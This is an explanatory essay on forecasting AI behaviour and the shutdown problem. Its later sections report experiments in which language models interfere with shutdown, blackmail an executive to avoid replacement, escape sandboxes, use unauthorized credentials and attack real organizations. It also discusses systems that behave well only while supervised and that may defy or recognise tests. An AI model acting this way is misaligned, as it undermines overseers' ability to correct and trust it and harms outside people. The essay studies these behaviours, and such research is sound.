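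Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short or a long run. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Each short run can then be exactly as good as at most one long run, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs of a short run and a long run. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* reaches the same conclusion from the behaviour designers want. The agent should spend resources to improve its results while the button is unpressed, but none to move between those results and shutdown, and no complete set of preferences fits this pattern.

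The Third Theorem concerns how much an agent would sacrifice. It keeps Completeness, Transitivity and Option Set Independence, and adds that the agent cares only about how well it does at each step and when the button is pressed. Suppose the fact-finding agent is patient enough to prefer 101 facts at the second step to 50 at the first, and is indifferent to an extra step in which it discovers nothing. It then prefers discovering no facts at the first step and 101 at the second to discovering 50 at the first and then being shut down, so it would give up all 50 facts to avoid an early shutdown. More patient agents would give up more, but impatient agents are less useful.

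Designers could try to train an aversion to interfering with the shutdown button. Thornley warns that the aversion might be too narrow. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still hide its behaviour, mislead its operators, make threats or build a decoy button. The aversion might also be too weak to stop the agent from interfering when it has an unusually good opportunity.

According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon's *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that the utility lost by evading shutdown should be infinitely larger than the utilities of the agent's tasks. Tolerating any finite shortfall from optimal utility would then not permit evasion. But an agent that followed this literally would also abandon any amount of useful work to reduce a tiny chance of evasion, and it would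 still need to recognize evasion in all its forms.

### When people ask the agent to stop

Thorstad replies to the First Theorem with the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it than drop it, but drops it when asked. Similarly, an agent that would rather keep running may prefer to stop once people ask it to. The request is also evidence that continuing could be disastrous. And an agent that respects people's wishes will not be indifferent between obeying and defying a request, so it does not meet Thornley's condition about attempts to manipulate the button.

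This reply works if the agent's goal includes what people want. For an agent that cares only about paperclips, a request to stop is evidence that people dislike what it is doing, but not that continuing will make fewer paperclips. Thorstad says that anyone who expects agents to care so little about people must argue for it, since failing to do everything people want is very different from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. That is fair, but anyone who predicts that the agent will comply also needs evidence about its goal.

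### Agents that are neutral about when they stop

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes agents that lack Completeness. They have preferences between runs of the same length but not between runs of different lengths, where lacking a preference means choosing at random. To train this behaviour, designers reduce an agent's reward for repeatedly choosing the same length and prevent it from remembering its earlier choices.

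Thornley argues that such an agent would not randomly choose to resist shutdown, because a competent agent gives some probability to every possible length of time before shutdown, whichever option it takes. It compares its options separately for each length. In the following example, the agent wants only paperclips, and resisting shutdown leaves it with one fewer.

| Choice | If it stops after one step | If it stops after two steps | Average |
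|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent resists shutdown because resisting gets it more paperclips on average. A neutral agent allows shutdown because doing so gets it one more paperclip whether it runs for a short or a long time. Neutral agents can still invest for the future. Thornley shows that, under some further conditions, they act as if they could not affect how long they run. Such an agent would give up earning its user $1 now to earn them $3 at the next step.

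The guarantee holds only if resisting shutdown makes the agent do worse at one length and no better at any other. Thornley thinks this is almost always true but describes exceptions. An agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because the site is convenient. Or it might take surviving an attempt to resist as evidence that it is powerful and could make ten paperclips at the second step. Thornley replies that surviving after very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put almost no effort into resisting. In the example, that effort raises its chance of a second step from 10% to only 10.01%.

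A neutral agent that is only near-optimal might still resist shutdown if doing so loses it just one paperclip, because it might ignore so small a loss and nothing else in its preferences stops it. The loss has to exceed the agent's tolerance. Thornley suggests several ways to increase it, such as making resistance use up resources, refusing to trade with agents that resist, and training even a weak and patchy aversion to resisting.

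Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up too much reward. He discusses experiments by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins on small grids where pressing a button made the game longer. The agents learned to choose among the available lengths at random and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in each. But if the short game offers one coin and the long game 100, an agent that picks each length half of the time averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent gets 100. The loss grows without limit as the number of coins in the long game increases.

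This loss arises only when the agent controls how long it runs. If people decide when to stop it, a neutral agent can do as well as any other in the time they allow. If they want it to protect itself, for example by avoiding traffic, they would have to give it another reason to.

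## Agents that can respond to being predicted

The forecasts so far did not affect the agents they were about. But some agents know that someone is predicting them, and the prediction can change what is worth doing. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already examined the agent and put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing, or left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows all this, and knows that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make.

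*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) sets out the two standard ways to value these choices. *Evidential decision theory* values an action by the expected results given that the agent takes it. One-boxing is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, because the predictor probably foresaw it, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. *Causal decision theory* counts only what the action causes. The choice can't change what is already in the opaque box, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever the predictor did.

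Whether the choice is a shared feature depends on which theory the agent follows. The table assumes that the agent doesn't randomize.

| Tolerance | Near-optimal evidential agents | Near-optimal causal agents |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | All one-box | All two-box |
| $2,000 | All one-box | May do either |
| $1,000,000 | May do either | May do either |

At a tolerance of $2,000, the evidential agent's choice is fixed because it expects $979,000 less from two-boxing than from one-boxing. Its choice would stay fixed even if the predictor were right only 51% of the time. To forecast that choice, we need to know which decision theory the agent uses, but not the details of its thinking. Two equally competent agents that both want money and believe the same things can make opposite choices, because "optimal" has no definite meaning here until we specify a decision theory. Neal similarly expects much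 of a predictor's skill to come from working out which method each person will use.

Near-optimality cannot explain how the predictor is right 99% of the time for a causal agent with a tolerance of $2,000. The predictor must be using something else, such as the habits of similar people. In one of Neal's scenarios, the predictor sorts people into categories and relies on what most people in each category have done before.

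An agent can also make its choice unpredictable by randomizing. Neal considers people who one-box with a probability of either 80% or 20%, and a predictor that can tell the two kinds apart but cannot foresee the random draw. If it fills the box for the first kind, they get the million for certain and an extra $1,000 a fifth of the time. If it fills the box for everyone who is more than 50% likely to one-box, each of their policies is worth between $1,000,000 and $1,000,500. At a tolerance of $2,000, the near-optimal policies then share only a probability of one-boxing above 50%. Nozick avoided this by stipulating that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomizes.

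### Finding out how an agent decides

A forecaster who knows an agent's decision theory may also need to know how the agent thinks the predictor in Newcomb's problem works. Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate people's thoughts, and that on some views of consciousness nobody could tell whether they were the original person or the simulation. If the simulation one-boxes, its choice causes the predictor to fill the box. Suppose a causal agent thinks it is equally likely to be either and cares only about the original's winnings. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 if the agent is the simulation and loses $1,000 if it is the original, so it is better by $499,500 on average.

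An AI system's decision theory has to be found by testing, and training can change it. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, the language model Kimi K2.6 played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Two copies that cooperated got 1 point each, two that defected got nothing, and a lone defector got 2 points while the other copy lost 1. The training compared each answer with others from the same batch, which favoured defection. Afterwards, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct when asked directly. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did not have this extra training, each preferred *functional decision theory* in all 100 answers. That theory treats a choice as the output of a procedure that copies and predictors may also be running, and it recommends one-boxing.

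The size of the gap between the options' expected values can matter too. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* describes an informal test in which seven leading models of early 2026 all chose one box. The tester then asked what they would do if the million were only $1,001. At 99% accuracy, evidential decision theory then favours two-boxing, but only by about $19. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. Grok calculated almost the same values as DeepSeek and still chose one box. The questions were hypothetical, so the answers are weak evidence of what the models would do with real money.

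### A second aim within the tolerance

If several policies are good enough, an agent can use the choice between them to pursue something else. At the estuary with ε = 5, a predictor who spreads probability evenly over the ferry and the three bridge roads gives the bridge 75%. But a driver who enjoys boats, and picks the near-optimal route with the most time on one, would take the ferry every time. A predictor who also treated each trip as independent would give ten ferry trips in a row a probability of about one in a million.

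At ε = 3, every near-optimal route crosses the bridge, so a driver who settles on one of these routes will cross it even if they love boats. A second aim that only selects among near-optimal policies can't remove a feature they all share, but it may favor a policy that lacks a feature most of them have. Predicting that each near-optimal policy is equally likely is reasonable only if nothing systematic decides between them.

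Some agents add a second aim to their main goal instead of pursuing that aim only within a fixed tolerance. If the agent chooses perfectly, a second aim worth at most c can reduce how well it achieves the main goal by at most c, as with the driver who also valued scenery. A predictor who knows only that the agent's other interests are minor can therefore set ε to c and look for shared features as before.

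A second aim also affects which suboptimal actions to expect from an agent. Competent agents tend to make their mistakes where little is at stake, but an agent with a second aim may choose actions that are much worse for its main goal. Suppose the driver likes watching seals, and a ferry trip provides 1 unit of seal-watching while the shortcut over the sands, worth only 40 for the main goal, provides 30. At ε = 3, a driver who randomizes can take the ferry on 75% of trips, for an average of 0.75 units, or the shortcut on 5% of trips, for an average of 1.5. The shortcut therefore provides more seal-watching within the same tolerance, even though it is by far the worst route for the main goal. The ε/g bound still holds because it doesn't depend on the agent's reasons, but this driver will take the shortcut as often as the bound allows.

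### Forecasts that change the incentives

A forecast can change the values it predicts if people act on it. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of an epidemic forecast. If the forecast leads to drastic public health measures, the disease may spread less than predicted, and the forecast will look wrong in hindsight.

Suppose the council reads a prediction that drivers will cross the bridge and introduces a toll. A toll that takes t points from the driver reduces the margin of "crosses the bridge" from 4 to 4 − t.

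| Toll | Near-optimal drivers at ε = 3 |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | All cross the bridge |
| 1 to 7 | May cross the bridge or take the ferry |
| More than 7 | All take the ferry |

In general, a feature with margin m remains shared by all near-optimal policies after a penalty t only if m − t > ε. Even a confident, correct forecast can therefore become unreliable after a small response to it. If the penalized step is a landmark, an agent that still reaches its goal must take that step whatever the penalty, but a large penalty can make the goal not worth reaching.

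Closing the bridge would make the ferry the best of the known routes. If the overseer wanted to stop people crossing the bridge, the closure would achieve that, even though it would make the forecast wrong. But the overseer would then need a new forecast of what the agent will do instead, which may depend on options that nobody had a reason to look for while the bridge was open.

The economist Robert Lucas made a related point about government policy in 1976, now known as the *Lucas critique*. Patterns in past data reflect decisions that people made under the old policy, and a new policy can change those decisions. We can't predict how many drivers would pay the toll from a thousand days on which everyone crossed the bridge for free, but we can predict it from the value of each route. Forecasting from an agent's goal has this advantage as long as the new policy doesn't change the goal.

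### Forecasts that come true

In a 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes two replies published in 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and the other by Herbert Simon. Both proved that, under some conditions, a forecast exists that accounts for its own effect.

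Suppose that drivers dislike traffic, and the share of them who take a bridge is 90% minus half of the published forecast of that share. A forecast of 90% leads to a share of 45%, but a forecast of 60% comes true. A forecaster could find the 60% forecast by publishing the latest actual share each day. If the first forecast were 90%, the next ones would be 45%, 67.5% and about 56%, gradually approaching 60%. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a model *performatively stable* if its predictions are the best possible for the outcomes they produce.

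A stable forecast may not exist if people respond abruptly. Suppose the council closes the bridge whenever the forecast probability of a crossing is above 50%, and the driver crosses whenever it is open. No single forecast is stable, and a forecaster who keeps updating to the latest result alternates between 0% and 100% forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) discusses an example with this structure.

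Farina and Perdomo restore stability by letting the forecaster choose at random between models. In the bridge example, a forecaster could publish 50% and 51% equally often. The driver would then cross half the time, and no fixed forecast would fit the resulting record much better. They prove that a broad class of learning methods produces such stable mixtures however people respond, though stable forecasts aren't necessarily informative.

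Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that forecasts can match the observed frequencies and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose an event's probability always becomes whatever the forecast says, so the forecaster's choice of forecast also determines how likely the event is. A forecast of 50% is then perfectly calibrated but no better than a coin toss at predicting the outcome, while a forecast of 100% would always be right.

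An overseer can often avoid the problem by making a separate forecast for each way it might respond. For example, the council could predict that the driver will cross the bridge if it is open and take the ferry if it is closed. That prediction stays true whatever the council does, as long as the driver reacts to the closure and not to the forecast itself.

### When no single action is shared

In the game of matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. One player wins a penny from the other if the coins match, and loses one if they differ. Let the predictor be the player who wants a match. If the agent shows heads with probability h, and the predictor knows h, the predictor will choose the likelier side. The agent's expected result is then

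−|2h − 1|

The best policy is h = 50%, which has a value of 0, so neither heads nor tails is a shared feature. At ε = 0.1, the near-optimal policies have h between 45% and 55%. Their shared feature is that someone who knows only h can guess the coin correctly at most 55% of the time.

This feature depends on what the predictor does. If the predictor tosses a fair coin, all of the agent's policies are worth 0 and share nothing informative. If the predictor shows heads 60% of the time whatever the agent does, the agent's best policy is to always show tails, which earns 0.2 per game.

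The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1973 that play can look random when each player has small reasons, hidden from the other, for preferring one action. An agent's secondary aims can therefore make it as unpredictable as if it were randomizing deliberately.

An agent can also make itself less predictable by adding options. Scriven (1965) gives a Cold War example in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*. A defender can protect only one city, and stops an attack there 75% of the time. If the attacker chooses at random between two cities, the defender succeeds 37.5% of the time. With five cities, this falls to 15%, but the attacker sometimes has to choose a less valuable target.

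### Acting contrary to a forecast

Scriven's main argument is that some choices are unpredictable even with complete knowledge of the agent. Suppose an agent wants above all to prove the predictor wrong, knows everything the predictor knows, and has time to work out what it implies. If this information implied a particular choice, the agent would work that out and choose something else. The information therefore cannot imply a correct prediction.

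"Above all" here means that surprising the predictor is worth more than the difference between the best and worst options, which is 60 points at the estuary. An agent that values surprise less can still defy some forecasts. At ε = 3, a driver who settles on one route and gains nothing from surprise may defy a forecast of the coast road, because doing so loses 1 point, but not a forecast of the bridge, because that loses at least 4. A reward for surprise acts as a penalty on the predicted step, so the bridge forecast stays reliable only if surprise is worth less than 1 point.

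If the predictor has to reveal its forecast, even a simple machine can be built to make the forecast false. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box that flashes red when someone enters the prediction "green", and green when someone enters "red". More knowledge or computing power doesn't help the predictor, because the box acts after it receives the prediction. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes the conflict as logical, since an accurate predictor and an agent that always defies the predictor's forecast cannot both operate.

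Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes works in the same way. Neal notes that the predictor can never be right about a person who takes both boxes if they see the million and only the empty box if they don't. Taking both boxes costs this person nothing, but leaving the $1,000 when the other box is empty costs them $1,000. A near-optimal agent with a tolerance below $1,000 wouldn't leave the money unless it valued being unpredictable.

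If the forecast is secret, the agent has to work it out. Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, object that Scriven assumes the predictor and the agent can both finish their calculations, even though each has to work out what the other will calculate. A predictor with enough computing power could predict any given agent, and an agent with enough could evade any given predictor, but it doesn't follow that both could finish against each other. Hibbard, in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, reaches a similar result for programs that try to predict or evade each other's sequences of zeros and ones, and calls the contest an arms race in computing resources.

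This is a disadvantage for overseers who are less capable than the agent they are predicting. Current AI systems already reason well about such situations. DTBench, a set of questions about decision theory, includes 407 with objectively correct answers. They cover cases where someone faithfully predicts a model's behaviour or where it meets near-copies of itself. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly, compared with 40% for random guessing according to Epoch AI, a research group. Doing well on these questions doesn't mean that a model will try to defy forecasts, but overseers should not assume that it can't.

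Overseers may still know something that the agent doesn't know they know, but using a forecast can reveal it. In another of Scriven's examples, an insurer refuses to cover a driver with a bad record. The driver sees that the insurer expects an accident, takes more care and avoids one. Scriven concludes that a predictor with secret information should save it until there is a lot to gain, because the agent may adapt once the predictor has acted on it.

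## Whether trained AI systems show the predicted features

Most results in the earlier sections apply to agents that come close to the best possible value for some goal, so anyone applying them to a trained AI system must first specify the goal. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a language model made by Anthropic, rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities. The model is therefore within 10.4 percentage points of the best possible score, which makes it near-optimal for this test at that tolerance. But the score doesn't depend on whether the model would use a password that nobody had given it, so it gives an overseer almost no evidence about that.

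Developers know which score they trained a system to raise, but the system normally receives no more reward once it is in use. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) point out in a footnote to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that reward changes a network during training but doesn't ensure that the network will pursue reward in situations unlike those it trained on.

Suppose a driver learned the estuary trip by being praised for every early arrival. The driver may now care about arriving early, care about praise, or just have a habit of turning left at the church. All three produce the same record until the bridge closes. Then a driver who cares about arriving early looks for the ferry, while a driver with only the habit turns left and gets stuck. An AI system that scores well in training may therefore fail in a new setting, or it may skilfully pursue a goal that nobody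 chose.

### Equally good systems that choose differently

McCoy, Min and Linzen's *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) shows how large the differences can be. They trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, varying only random details such as the order of the training examples. On new examples similar to the training examples, all 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

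Every version scores within 1.2 points of the best of the 100 on the ordinary test. But they don't all follow the rule that swapping subject and object changes the meaning, because a system could ignore that rule and still score almost as well on ordinary examples. In the terms used earlier, the rule had a small margin in training and a large one on the new questions.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many systems that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. They found that underspecification affected systems for image recognition, medicine and language. For instance, systems that read retinal photographs equally well in testing differed in accuracy on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training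 data.

Later work found a similar effect in the character of a much larger model. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a selection of unrelated questions about 20% of the time. Another version, trained to write the same code for users who had asked for it for a computer security class, did not change like this, so no one could have predicted from the code alone which model would become hostile.

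A single system can also change its choices as it learns. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) called this *policy churn*. In standard agents learning Atari video games, a few updates changed the preferred action in a large fraction of the states. They suggested that churn might help by making the agents explore. Tang and Berseth (2024) found that churn in an agent's value estimates and churn in its policy can increase each other, and that reducing them can improve learning.

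Switching between nearly tied actions barely lowers an agent's score. An overseer who has studied one version of a system therefore shouldn't assume that the next version will make the same choices, unless those choices made a large difference to the score in training.

### Power-seeking without optimality

A theorem about optimal policies may not apply to trained systems if they are not optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker condition called *retargetability*. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a decision. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if a rearrangement of the setting turns every case where A is likelier into one where B is likelier. If n different rearrangements each do this, and no two ever produce the same version of the setting, then at least n times as many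 versions favour B as favour A.

Their introductory example is a simplified Pac-Man game with three endings: a cherry, an apple, and death by a ghost. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the endings in six ways, and death is best in two of them. A player who always picks the best ending therefore survives in the other four. But a procedure doesn't have to pick the best ending to be retargetable. One that receives a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1 is also retargetable, and it survives for five of the six numbers. A procedure that ignores utilities and picks an ending at random is retargetable too, and it survives two times in three.

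Turner and Tadepalli next consider Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure and avoids traps. The game was long hard for AI agents because its rewards are rare. In the simplest version of the example, the player's first move can be down, left, right, up or jump. Suppose the player takes whichever move has the highest immediate reward, and that move is down. Swapping the rewards of down and jump makes the player jump, and similar swaps work for the other three moves. Five different rewards can be assigned to the moves in 120 ways. The player goes down in 24 of these and does something else in 96, four times as many. A player who always goes down, whatever the rewards are, is not retargetable and has no such tendency.

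The forecast "something else" just lumps together four of the five moves. It becomes interesting when the larger set contains outcomes that require the same behaviour, such as staying alive. The result then depends on whether rewards are rearranged among first moves or among endings. Suppose that every first move except down kills the player and leads to the same game-over screen, while down leads to nine other endings. If rewards are rearranged among the first moves, down is best in only 20% of versions, so most versions favour death. If they are rearranged among the endings, down is best in 90%, so most favour survival. A predictor has to know which case fits the system before using these percentages.

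For a trained system, the procedure is the training process, which takes in a reward function and produces a policy. A weak training method may produce an agent that never leaves the game's first room, whatever reward the designers choose. A more powerful method could produce an agent that goes almost anywhere the reward favours. Turner and Tadepalli argue that stronger training methods will therefore be more retargetable and have stronger tendencies of this kind, and they speculate that such methods may eventually produce agents that take power from people.

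The first half of this argument is convincing, since a training method is more useful if developers can use it for more tasks. But developers do not choose goals at random, which was also a problem with the earlier counts of reward functions. A method that can produce agents for almost any goal can also produce the unusual agents that do not seek power, if developers can specify what they want and check that they got it.

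### Trained agents and Turner's doubts

Krakovna and Kramar's argument about shutdown, described earlier, applies this kind of count to agents that have finished training. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* also uses the fact that an agent can enter the shutdown state only once but can keep returning to some other states. If the discount factor is 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 100 in total, so a one-time reward for shutting down would have to be 100 to match it.

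This advantage depends on the rewards being positive. If every step brought a penalty, the penalties would add up for as long as the agent stayed active, and it might prefer one large penalty to a small one repeated forever. The theorem also assumes that training produces an agent with a stable goal. The 100 versions of BERT had learned different habits that happened to score well, and it would be hard to say what goal any of them had.

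Turner has become one of the sharper critics of how people use the original theorems. The original paper, by Turner and colleagues, left extending the theory from optimal policies to learned ones for future work, and made no claims about when large-scale power-seeking by AI might become plausible. In a 2023 post about the retargetability result, Turner wrote of sometimes fantasizing about retracting the earlier paper so it would stop misleading people into thinking that optimal policies are practically relevant to forecasting what reinforcement learning produces. Turner objects that even if most reward functions have a power-seeking optimal policy, which Turner does not dispute, we cannot infer from this what a network learns when developers train it with one of those functions.

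*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a different way that training could produce a system that seeks power. A system that has acquired a misaligned goal may behave well while it expects supervisors to penalize bad behaviour. Rewarding this good behaviour reinforces the misaligned goal behind it. When the system detects that training is over, it seeks power more openly. This could happen even if misaligned goals were rare among all possible goals. The account is difficult to test because it implies that good behaviour under supervision is weak evidence about unsupervised behaviour.

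### Experiments on shutdown and self-preservation

Researchers at Palisade, a non-profit group, gave language models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they could finish. In the first results, from May 2025, the prompt included an instruction to allow the shutdown. OpenAI's codex-mini interfered with the shutdown mechanism in 12 of 100 runs and o3 in 7, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. Without the instruction, codex-mini interfered in more than half of the runs, Gemini in 9 and Claude in 3.

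Some models that Palisade tested later interfered much more. *Existential Indifference* (2026) cites the group's highest rate, 97%, which occurred under explicit instructions not to interfere. Palisade found that rates rose when the prompt emphasized the model's own survival. Placing the instruction in the system prompt, which normally contains the developer's standing instructions, made models less likely to obey it. This would be surprising if the models were only ranking instructions by authority.

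The main alternative to self-preservation is that the models were trying to complete their task. They were told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent this. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, examined the early cases in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). When they rewrote the prompt to make clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini complied every time. For those models in that setting, confusion about priorities seems a better explanation than a desire to survive. But it doesn't explain why mentioning the model's survival made a difference in Palisade's later tests.

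An agent that resists shutdown only to finish a task still resists shutdown, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, so an overseer may not care much which explanation is right. But the explanation affects how we should expect the agent to behave in other situations. If it resists because an instruction was unclear, a clearer one should fix the problem, and the agent should stop resisting once its task is done. We can't infer either of these if the agent values its own survival.

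*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) tested 16 models in a more dramatic scenario. Each model acted as an email agent at a fictional company and learned about an executive's secret and the executive's plan to replace it. The scenario was designed so that blackmail was one of few ways to avoid replacement.

| Model | Runs in which it attempted blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
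| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

Direct instructions not to do such things reduced the rates but did not eliminate them.

These figures come from a story that strongly suggests blackmail as the next step, and a model trained on many thrillers may continue it in the expected way. Lynch and colleagues tried to check for this by having Claude Opus 4 consider whether the situation was real. The model attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. If it were only playing a part, we might expect the opposite. However, the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, and a model's statement that a scene is real can be part of the story. At the least, the difference means that a low rate of blackmail when a model recognizes a test may be a poor guide to how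 it acts otherwise.

Migliarini and colleagues (2026) test for self-preservation in a less dramatic scenario by asking a model to decide whether a company should upgrade its software. The model is the existing system in one version and its proposed replacement in the other. According to *Existential Indifference*, they infer self-preservation when a model invents switching costs to defend its place as the existing system but dismisses the same costs as the replacement. The role swap controls well for an honest preference against upgrades. It can't exclude role-play, because a model could argue for whichever side the prompt assigns to it.

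*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) has a small language model choose between the words KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. The paper counts KEEP as avoiding shutdown within the benchmark but denies that this demonstrates a motive or an intention. It also describes a study by Potter and colleagues (2026) of models that act to preserve another model. Such models might be following something broader than self-interest, such as a habit of treating deletion as harm.

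These experiments show that some capable models will interfere with a shutdown or an announced replacement under some conditions. The rates range from 0% to 97% depending on the model and the wording of the prompt. A feature shared by near-optimal agents would not vary that much with a few sentences unless those sentences changed the agent's goal. With language models they often do, because a prompt partly describes what the model should pursue. An instruction to allow shutdown, for example, can make complying part of the task.

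### Experiments on gathering resources

Fewer controlled studies concern resources. Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language-model agents into a simulated world where they could move, gather energy, share it, reproduce and attack each other. Nobody told the agents to survive. When energy was extremely scarce, the strongest models attacked others at rates above 80%. In another test, the agents were told to fetch a treasure on the far side of a lethal zone. Compliance fell from 100% without the lethal zone to 33% with it.

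Finishing the assigned task doesn't obviously explain the attacks, since the agents had no assigned task that required energy. But a world with energy, death and rivals resembles a survival game, and the models' training data includes a lot of text about how people play those, so the attacks may be imitation. In the treasure test, turning back could reflect a reasonable judgement that the agent would die before completing the errand. To distinguish this from a preference for survival, an experimenter would need cases where the agent could certainly complete the errand but would die afterwards.

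*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) measured how instructions affect whether a model's answers show behaviour such as avoiding shutdown or copying itself, as decided by a judge. Qwen3-30B Instruct's answers showed such behaviour 81.69% of the time when the prompt ended with a short text encouraging it, and 2.82% of the time when the text discouraged it. The model's capability was identical in both conditions. This is useful to developers who write the prompts, but anyone else who can write them could encourage the behaviour.

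### When models can reach outside their limits

Experiments closer to ordinary work use a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Claude models routine tasks in sandboxes that Anthropic had weakened on purpose. A resource outside each sandbox would help the model finish its task, but the model was not supposed to have it.

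Recent Claude models reached outside their sandbox in between a fifth and a third of cases, but they went on to behave in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models did. The distinction matters because an agent can look beyond its limits by accident or out of curiosity and then stop. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules and giving the model a way to report weaknesses, reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96%. Starting from a third of cases, a 96% reduction would leave about one in 75.

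Pogorelec reports how often models showed a narrower behaviour, using credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 did this in 3.1% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and the older Claude Mythos 5 in 39%.

Suppose outside help would raise the chance of finishing the task by 50 percentage points. If finishing is all that counts, a model that takes the help in 39% of scenarios loses about 30 points on average by declining it in the rest. The newer model, which takes it in 3.1%, loses about 48, so it is further from optimal. It makes more sense to say that the newer model pursues a different goal, such as finishing the task within the rules, or that it holds back for some other reason.

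The rate may be low because Mythos 5.2 identifies the situation as a possible test. According to Pogorelec, its outputs mentioned this possibility more often than those of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic accepts that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The low rate may therefore reflect some mixture of better values and better recognition of tests, and the proportions can't be worked out from the rate alone.

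Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), it took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

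A belief that everything it met was part of the exercise cannot fully explain the model's attacks. The institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the rate of attacks did not fall. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so its answers were a bad guide to what it did when an attack would help it complete the task.

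*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. After finding these cases, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity. Predictors would benefit more from knowing how often models cross a limit when they can and when doing so would help them. Four in 481 million doesn't measure this, because most of those transcripts offered no opportunity for such an incident.

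Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes a similar incident at OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

People disagree about whether the incidents are evidence of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic wrote to Congress that they were not, and that the cases were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". The company later backed away from this claim. The mistake with the internet connection explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why some runs went on to do harm there. The UK institute's replays also suggest that correcting a model's false belief is not always enough.

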